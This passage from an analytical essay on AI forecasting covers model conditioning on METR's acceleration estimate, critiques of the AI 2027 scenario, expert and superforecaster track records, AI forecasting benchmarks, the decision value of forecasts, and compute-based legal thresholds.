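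The method in the first row is called conditioning. The modellers kept the inputs' ranges unchanged, discarded every simulation that did not match the observed acceleration, and looked at when the remaining ones reached the milestone. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 would have reached an acceleration of 1.7 by November. Conditioning on this one observation also gives estimates of several quantities that nobody had observed directly. In the typical remaining run, for example, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the modellers also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the milestone dates moved later, because the remaining runs were speeding up less sharply.

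Filtering keeps the model's equations and attributes the surprise to unusual inputs, but an event that the model gave a 4% chance is also a reason to doubt the equations. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure of the model and gave 10% to a rival that put the chance of the same event at 40%. Multiplying each prior by its prediction gives 0.036 for the model and 0.040 for the rival, so the rival is now slightly more credible. The February 2027 date depends on a model that had just failed an important test, which is a reason to prefer the simpler extrapolations.

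Lifland and colleagues examined whether the inputs or the equations were wrong, but they called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their main suspicions concerned coding at levels close to the Automated Coder. The speed-up from AI must recently have grown by a larger factor per index point than before. Davidson similarly concluded from METR's report that a moderate rise in capability had produced a large rise in research labour.

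The model's history also supports this. The largest single reason its dates moved later in December 2025 was that it assumed a smaller effect of AI assistance before full coding automation, and that estimate seems to have been too low in 2026. The old AI 2027 model assumed a larger effect, partly because of its bug. If METR is right, that assumption was closer to the actual effect.

### Objections to the new dates

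Filtering also treats the 1.7 as a fact. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the AI Futures Project acknowledges that this figure has much less public support than the rise in benchmark scores. If a report like METR's is five times as likely to appear when the true acceleration is at least 1.7 as when it is lower, a 4% prior rises to 17%, which is still far from certain. The factor of five is invented, and someone who trusts METR's access to Anthropic's internal data could reasonably choose a higher one.

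Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the labour uplift needed to explain the acceleration is implausible. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, before giving up its AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of compute. That implies an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12. However, the survey compared OpenAI's newest AI with GPT-5.2, so it left out any help GPT-5.2 already gave.

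Extra experiments could account for part of the difference. In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling experiment compute alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which caught up with the leading public models although its reported results on research automation look less dramatic than Anthropic's. This counts against the idea that AI assistance already determines which company leads, but it provides little evidence about how fast Anthropic is moving.

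Tadepalli also objects that, once AI can do AI research, the AI Futures Model treats expertise in everything else as the next milestone in the same progression. People who expect a slower transition usually doubt this step, because an AI that is superb at AI research may still lack data about law, medicine or management. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report doesn't address this doubt.

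ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, presents a variant of the AI Futures Model that splits research taste into two skills. One is predicting which small experiments will work at full scale, which a company can check and train for. The other is judging whether a measured improvement has any real value, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve as fast as the original model assumes, AI matches top experts in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, the date is February 2029. No one has measured how fast the second skill improves, though Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work suggest that judgement lags behind coding.

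Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to stress-test influential models like these by publishing sensitivity analyses and regularly comparing predictions with outcomes. The AI Futures Project does a fair amount of this itself. It lets website visitors change the inputs, and it published the 4% figure that made its model look bad. But its members still choose the equations and the tests.

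### What a scenario adds

A scenario has to describe what companies and governments are doing on the dates that a simulation outputs. *AI 2027* includes a fictional company called OpenBrain, the theft of AI models, a Chinese national project and two endings. The writers worked through one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. This process forces writers to state assumptions that a model can leave out, such as how well a company protects its systems.

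Readers can mistake a vivid story for the central forecast, as happened with AI 2027. The writers chose 2027 as the most likely year, but their medians were later because the distribution had a long tail of late dates. *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. In November 2025 the writers added a note to the scenario to correct the misunderstanding.

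Concrete details also make a scenario easy to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the growth of each quantity with its growth in the scenario, so growth that took 20 months instead of 15 would score 75%. They first put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. By August 2026 they put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Kokotajlo also used the pace to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, which would be mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and early 2028 at 60%.

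Some of the story's predictions for mid-2026 had failed. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, and the leading American companies had probably not reached the level of security described in the story. The largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, although the modellers suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

An average pace can also hide the most important quantity. In August, AI's contribution to research lagged far behind the scenario's other measures. 凤凰网 reports that in November the modellers estimated this contribution was about five months ahead of the scenario, because their reconstruction reaches an acceleration of 1.7 only in about April 2027. Research did not speed up that much in three months. Much of the change came from better information about months the modellers had already graded, since METR dates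 the faster progress to October 2025.

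## Surveys, tournaments and the accuracy of past forecasts

Even the most mathematical of these models depends on guesses, such as how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs. In judgemental forecasting, researchers ask people for their predictions directly instead of using a model. They collect these predictions through surveys, tournaments that score the participants, and question platforms such as Metaculus, where anyone can post a forecast and revise it later. Tournaments often include superforecasters, who have proved unusually accurate on short-range questions, mostly about world events.

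### Scoring a probability

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to each of ten events, and eight of them happen. The calibration is perfect, but the forecaster had no idea which two would fail. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell events apart:

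Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events and eight of them happen. Those eight add 0.04 each and the other two add 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16. Someone who gave 95% to those eight and 5% to the other two would score 0.0025, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

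Both measures need many resolved questions, which the large platforms have. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. AGI forecasts have no such record. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

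### Surveys and platforms

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2061. Grace and colleagues report that the date was almost the same in the 2022 survey but moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey, the first since ChatGPT's release.

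The wording of the question can move the answer even further. In 2023, asking for probabilities instead of years moved the 50% date 17 years later. The method of analysis also affects the result. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. For example, if three researchers give chances of 60%, 10% and 5% for the same year, their mean is 25% but their median is 10%.

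On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). If 2055 had been a good central estimate, later news should have been about as likely to push it back as to bring it forward. One large move doesn't prove that the forecasters were biased, because a single surprise can justify it. Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models all moved in the same direction, and they consider this a stronger signal because the methods are independent. The methods seem less independent than that, because the people behind them saw the same new AI models and many read one another's forecasts.

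### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. It rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release.

Their forecasts for AI inputs were low. Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared them with the inputs to Epoch's Direct Approach model:

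| | Epoch | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Spending growth explained more of the difference in dates than any other input. Spending takes almost seven years to double at 11% a year, but less than ten months at the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Cottier and colleagues measured. The tournament's growth rates are averages for 2024 to 2050, so they could still be right if spending stops growing for a long time. The forecasts for 2024 already look low. Meta's Llama 3.1 used 30.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour, and it probably wasn't that year's most expensive model.

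The forecasters gave reasons that sounded sensible. Some thought that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, or that technology companies were running out of easy money. One team argued that a shortage of text would limit model size, so GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. GPT-4 came out within five months of the tournament's end and was trained with more than 30 times as much compute as Chinchilla.

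Participants also didn't believe the results the model calculated from their inputs. From the superforecasters' inputs, it calculated a 53% chance of transformative AI (AI that makes the world economy grow more than 15% in a year) by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75%.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, including four about AI test results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened:

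| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Caution about technology in general doesn't explain these misses, because the same people were too optimistic about green technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

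Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The typical member of either group didn't beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

### The LEAP panel

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month for three years. Many of the same people answer repeatedly, so researchers can see how individuals change their minds, which separate surveys can't show.

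*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level when the panel began. The experts expected large effects, but far smaller ones than AI company leaders were warning of. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from individuals' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts, which a median doesn't show. For example, the top quarter of experts gave at least a 50% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of a famous set of mathematics problems) by 2030, while the bottom quarter gave a chance of 10% or less.

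One LEAP survey result was also easy to misread. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what share of the panel would later choose each one. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these predictions as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But a panellist certain of moderate progress might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and that answer would have been reported as a 20% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

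Panellists have since raised their expectations. In spring 2026 they again answered a question about AI's impact by 2040, using a ten-level scale on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters' average had risen from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. METR had measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. At the 131-day doubling time since 2023, that figure would reach eight hours in about six months.

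### How the forecasts fared

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Todd had predicted faster progress than most, but some of those forecasts were still far off. For FrontierMath, Todd had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The top score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that even the top quarter of LEAP's superforecasters, who expected the most progress, had set their threshold at 60% by 2030.

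The largest forecasting error was in research mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, 28 years before that date. The median LEAP expert had given a 10% chance of AI solving or helping to solve one by 2027, and Todd had given 7% by December 2027.

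Todd blames two mistakes for the forecasts that were too slow. In early 2025, Todd often forecast a pace between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one that followed, but progress stayed on the faster trend. Todd also didn't appreciate that, early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Company leaders' predictions were mostly slightly too early. Todd found that what they predicted for the next six months usually happened in six to 18 months. This is a good record compared with the other groups', but a delay of a year still matters. Time horizons are doubling every 131 days, so in a year they would grow from one-hour tasks to seven-hour tasks.

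Some groups predicted 2025 quite well. The forecasting project AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of that year, and Epoch AI published the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
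| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These respondents were unusually bullish, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were nearly right on FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. Their revenue forecasts were much further off. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error, because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year and many respondents had assumed it would double or triple. The superforecasters also underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

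The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. OpenAI did so in all three categories that remained in its framework, for which the median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

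Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd agreed, writing in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an earlier and more favorable assessment of the AI Impacts surveys, reviewed the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey after ChatGPT's release and concluded that researchers had got the overall pace "just right". The researchers' poor record on mathematics therefore doesn't show that they always underestimate AI.

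### How much the misses show

The superforecasters look worse than the domain experts on the tournament's AI questions, but the evidence against them is closer to one or two bad misses than to four, because the four outcomes in the table shared causes. Better language models, for example, raise scores on several tests at once. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply only about one chance in 32,000 of all four happening. If the outcomes always occurred together, that chance could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, 2.3%, or about one in 43. The same calculation for the domain experts gives a range from one in 500 to one in 12.

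Todd's examples overlap in the same way. The FrontierMath score and the Millennium Prize problem both depended on progress in mathematical reasoning, which came faster than almost anyone expected. Eighteen months is also a short period, and progress stayed on the fast trend throughout. If progress had slowed in 2025, the cautious forecasts would have looked more accurate.

Accuracy on short-range questions may be weak evidence of who is right about the long run. In the XPT, the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk by 2100 were all close to zero. The AI Digest survey likewise found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level AI early and those who expected it late. The XPT's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters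 gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

A few longer-range forecasts can now be checked. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year prediction. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions held up but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. Kokotajlo predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason. He also predicted that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the roughly 4 × 10^25 used for Llama 3.1. This is impressive over five years, but people remember the essay partly because it did well, so its success is limited evidence of how accurate such essays usually are.

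The record of past forecasts is also skewed towards questions that are easy to settle. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, gives its highest importance rating to a question about takeoff speed, measured as the time from automating 15% of labour to automating 60%, but marks it as possibly unresolvable. The list proposes a "resolution council" to judge the answers to such questions. Until someone sets one up, comparisons of forecasters will rest mainly on benchmark scores and company revenues.

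### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on predicting events whose outcomes are not yet known. About half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest from prediction platforms. In October 2025, superforecasters led the best model by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026. By July 2026, several systems were already statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

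That comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for how hard their questions were compared with newer ones. *The copier line* notes that the overall score gives 57 market questions the same total weight as 521 data questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that systems may be copying the market prices they see. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but a system that copies market prices would add little on questions that have no market.

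Metaculus has people and bots forecast the same new questions, which avoids the outdated comparison. Its team of ten professional forecasters beat the team of the ten best bots by 9 to 20 points per question in each quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points in summer 2026, too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Live tests like this are more trustworthy than tests on past events, because a model may have seen the answers to old questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) traces several premature claims of AI parity to this problem.

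Predicting scientific advances seems to be harder for AI, and it is closer to what forecasting AI development requires. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built the CUSP test from 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models whether an advance would happen, which approach would achieve it, how to achieve it and when it would appear. GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from four options 79% of the time. But it was right about whether an advance would happen only 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Its predicted dates were 9.5 months too late on average.

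CUSP probably understates the models' forecasting ability. It includes only advances that had happened by March 2026 and leaves out those that took longer, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would tend to predict dates that are too late. The yes-or-no questions can also depend on fine details, since some describe a real result and others a slightly altered version of it. GPT-5.4 was right only about 50% of the time even on results published before its training data ended, so the difficulty of predicting the future can't fully explain its low score. Wu and colleagues found that giving models more of the earlier literature improved their forecasts, but large errors remained.

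Researchers also don't know how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI forecasters at least as good as the best people on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are slow to test because nobody can score one unless its condition comes true.

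## Why better forecasts matter for decisions

A forecast, however accurate, helps someone make a decision only if it could change what they do. Decision theorists therefore measure its usefulness by its value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect a choice to turn out if they learn some fact before making it.

Suppose a funder can pay for a crash safety effort, built around protections that could be ready within a year, or a gradual one that builds up a research field. The funder puts the chance of fast AI progress at 30%. The payoffs, in invented units, are:

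| | Fast progress (30%) | Slow progress (70%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash effort | 100 | 20 | 44 |
| Gradual effort | 0 | 80 | 56 |

With no further information, the funder should choose the gradual effort, which has an expected payoff of 56. Perfect foresight would let the funder pick the better effort in each case, for an expected payoff of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80 = 86. Perfect foresight is therefore worth 86 − 56 = 30, which is the most any forecast could be worth.

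A forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether progress turns out fast or slow, predicts fast progress in 38% of cases, 24% correctly and 14% wrongly. After such a prediction the chance of fast progress is 63%, so the funder switches to the crash effort. The expected payoff is 0.24 × 100 + 0.14 × 20 + 0.56 × 80 = 71.6, which makes the forecast worth 15.6.

When a forecaster who is right 60% of the time predicts fast progress, the funder's estimate of its probability rises only to 39%. That is still above the 37.5% at which the crash effort becomes the better choice, so the funder switches, but the forecast is worth just 1.2. Forecasts with less than about 58% accuracy are worth nothing. A forecaster can also be right often without being useful, since someone who always predicts slow progress will be right 70% of the time but will never change the funder's mind.

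The argument for forecasting research needs four premises:

1. The best action depends on how AI develops.
2. Research can reduce the uncertainty about that.
3. The result arrives in time, and decision-makers believe it.
4. Someone then acts differently.

The example assumes all four. If the 80% forecast had only a 50% chance of arriving in time and, if it did, a 50% chance of being believed, its value would fall from 15.6 to 3.9.

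### Choices that depend on how AI develops

Barnett's case for forecasting depends mainly on the first premise. Anyone who wants to slow AI progress should look at access to chips if hardware drives that progress, or at where the best researchers work and how to influence them if software does.

Takeoff speed affects what safety researchers should work on. Drawing on Buck Shlegeris, Barnett argued that in a slow takeoff, society will see the problems coming and far more people will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The few people working on it early should then choose problems that the later researchers won't be able to solve in parallel. In a fast takeoff, those additional researchers never join, so the early group has to solve all the necessary problems itself.

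A wrong picture of future AI can also waste years of research. Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) gives the example of MIRI, which did not foresee the rise of large language models and so did not focus on making them safer.

Barnett cared much less about dates and saw little point in working out whether AGI would arrive in 2035 or 2038. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a forecast accurate to about a year could help people plan their careers and help governments decide when to tighten export controls. The commenter thought the better reason not to seek such precision was that nobody could achieve it.

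Sarma and colleagues agree with Barnett and call the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 one of "limited operational consequence". But they also warn that, if the shortest credible forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. A two-year programme that starts in 2026 would finish too late for AGI in 2027 but well before AGI in 2030. A three-year difference between forecasts matters when preparations would finish after the earlier date but before the later one. In 2023, this was rarely true of a choice between 2035 and 2038, but it is often true of the forecasts being compared now.

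### Whether research can reduce the uncertainty

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events or by deriving it from a well-tested theory. Neither exists for extinction from AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Governments should also give people good reasons for restricting what they do, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a guess is a good enough reason.

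Track records help little in judging forecasters of rare events, and for a while they can favour the less accurate forecaster. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. Until a catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average, a forecaster who correctly says 2% will score slightly worse each year than one who says 0%.

This is a good objection to basing a law on someone's estimate of a 5% or 20% chance of extinction, but it is much weaker against forecasts of measurable inputs. Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of different signals as high for trends in compute and capital investment, medium for the continuation of scaling laws, and low for specific AGI dates. That ranking seems right, although Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute shows that outsiders can misjudge even the inputs.

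Evidence on long-range forecasting is thin. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of experts' predictions fell towards chance over five years. A later study that included 25-year forecasts found a respectable Brier score of 0.07, but it dealt with features of world politics that change slowly, unlike AI.

A decision still depends on a probability when no one estimates it. The funder who chooses the gradual effort is acting as if the chance of fast progress were below 37.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to reduce this dependence by finding an action that works reasonably well in both cases.

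### In time, and believed

Some of the most important forecasting questions resolve too late to inform decisions. For example, nobody will be able to use the answer to whether AI will permanently disempower humanity. Sempere adds that prizes, even large ones, can distort such forecasts. Someone betting on whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth has a reason to say no, since a prize would mean little if the answer were yes.

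Measurements can be late too. METR's assessment of Anthropic described an acceleration that had begun thirteen months before publication. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and already needed two updates before the year ended. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that resembles quantitative finance, with analysts following many imperfect indicators and updating quickly.

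Decision-makers may ignore even a timely forecast. Governments and companies have had access to well-calibrated forecasts for years but mostly do not use them. Downing Street set up a forecasting operation and later disbanded it. One common explanation is that powerful people don't want anyone to score their judgement. Another is that a forecaster's average accuracy over hundreds of questions means little to a minister making one large decision.

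Much of the best evidence about AI is secret. Because of Anthropic's redactions, a government that wants to act on METR's conclusions has to take them largely on trust.

### Changing what someone does

Forecasting platforms have often asked questions that no decision depends on. As examples, Sempere lists the first few questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, including how many papers on natural language processing would appear on a preprint server between 2021 and 2030, and how much software and information services would contribute to American GDP at the end of 2030. Sempere would rather ask whether a particular safety research agenda will succeed, or whether a funder will renew its grants to an organisation. A funder could use those answers, although the questions are harder to resolve clearly.

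Even a relevant probability may not help someone decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can know an event has a 20% chance and still know little about whether a given action would change that chance. Wei Li, BlackRock's chief investment strategist, has called point forecasts over strategic horizons "basically pointless" and prefers scenarios. An investor exposed to a takeover, for example, needs to know how each outcome would affect the portfolio, not just who will probably win.

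The deeper difficulty may be that someone else has usually decided which questions matter before forecasters get involved. People decide this based on their goals and their picture of how the world works, often without noticing. A more accurate answer to a question they never asked doesn't change that picture. Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, reportedly found that some of the most useful material he received during the pandemic explained what was going on, more than it forecast what would happen. An official who understands how a virus spreads can work out what several different policies would do.

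Much of the research on AI forecasting can supply that kind of explanation. The research production function links compute and labour to the pace of progress, so a policymaker can change one input and see how the estimated pace changes. The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to choose questions by their value of information. In its method of conditional trees, experts name events that would greatly change their view of a larger question, such as the long-term risk from AI, and researchers then calculate how informative each event would be. This directs forecasters towards questions that could change a belief, but to help with a decision, that belief must also be relevant to a choice someone is about to make.

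### Forecasts that change what they predict

For a single decision-maker, free information can't have a negative expected value, because they can always ignore it. This no longer holds when competitors see the information too.

Suppose the 80% forecast is public, and that whenever it predicts fast progress, rival companies start racing and every outcome gets worse. It predicts fast progress 38% of the time. If each race lowers the outcome by 41 points, the average loss is 15.6 points, which cancels the forecast's entire value.

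Warnings about AI may already have had this effect. Sempere reproduces a 2023 post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about AI. Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people at OpenAI interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman has an interest in telling the story this way, and Yudkowsky's warnings were more arguments than forecasts. But a claim that AI could soon be enormously powerful could plausibly attract investors as well as critics.

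Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts can also help people coordinate. Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became an industry plan. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since every company knew it would fall behind if it progressed more slowly than the law predicted. A shared AI forecast could coordinate safety research in the same way, or it could lead every laboratory to try to advance faster than the forecast.

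A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If a high estimate of some danger leads people to reduce it, the forecast will look wrong afterwards. A forecaster could instead estimate what the risk would be without precautions, but Sempere points out that nobody can score that estimate once people have taken precautions.

Whether to publish should therefore be a separate decision. Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki's view that OpenAI's loss curve gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic made a different choice about METR's evidence. In such cases, a private report to regulators could keep some of the benefit of publication without informing rivals, though it would be harder for anyone else to check.

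### Scenarios, triggers and conditional forecasts

Since nobody can say when AGI will arrive, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. Officials could choose AI scenarios in the same way, including one in which AGI arrives within a few years.

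Sarma and colleagues give some weight to the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would be far worse than being prepared too soon. But they note that, taken to extremes, this argument can justify almost any spending. Premature rules can also favour large companies and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. In the funder's example, the gradual effort loses 100 if progress is fast, and the crash effort loses 60 if it is slow. Because these losses are unequal, the funder should switch to the crash effort when the probability of fast progress exceeds 37.5%, instead of 50%, but still needs to estimate that probability.

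They therefore favour investments that are useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. This leads them to ask what purpose better forecasts serve if the best strategy is to be adaptable.

If the funder in the example also has an adaptable option that yields 60 however fast AI progresses, that option is the best choice without a forecast, and the value of the 80% forecast falls from 15.6 to 11.6. If the adaptable option yields 70, the forecast is worth only 1.6. Good adaptable policies therefore partly substitute for forecasting, and the case for better forecasts is strongest where adaptable policies are poor. Sarma and colleagues respond that an adaptable government still has to know when to adapt, and that it can learn what to watch from better indicators.

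One proposal is to time different policies by different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to the capabilities a model has demonstrated and take effect before anyone deploys it. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are visible, but governments have to build the programmes in advance.

They also propose explicit triggers for reassessment, including an AI system that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would count against the assumptions behind the longer timelines.

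Both triggers may be met soon. METR's 50% time horizon was about 17 hours in April 2026, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. If it keeps doubling every 131 days, it will reach two working weeks around February 2027. In Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, Claude leads most of the company's research by mid-2027. A government that adopted these triggers when the RAND study came out might have had about a year to prepare its response.

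Sarma and colleagues nevertheless advise against automatic trip wires. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these. People dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Their advice makes sense for the content of a response, but the same history shows that a reassessment can easily end in no action. A middle option would be to decide in advance who must reassess, by what date, and what happens by default if they can't agree.

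Their third recommendation is conditional forecasts that compare different policies. Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown comes close to this, because it estimates when the same milestone would be reached with and without the slowdown. A government can use the gap between the two dates to judge what a limit on compute might achieve, even though both dates now look late given the newer trend.

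### Legal thresholds in operations

Some laws already depend on a forecast about compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The model's developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

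Compute is an attractive trigger for regulation because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it is only a proxy for capability, so setting a compute threshold means predicting that the models worth regulating will be above it.

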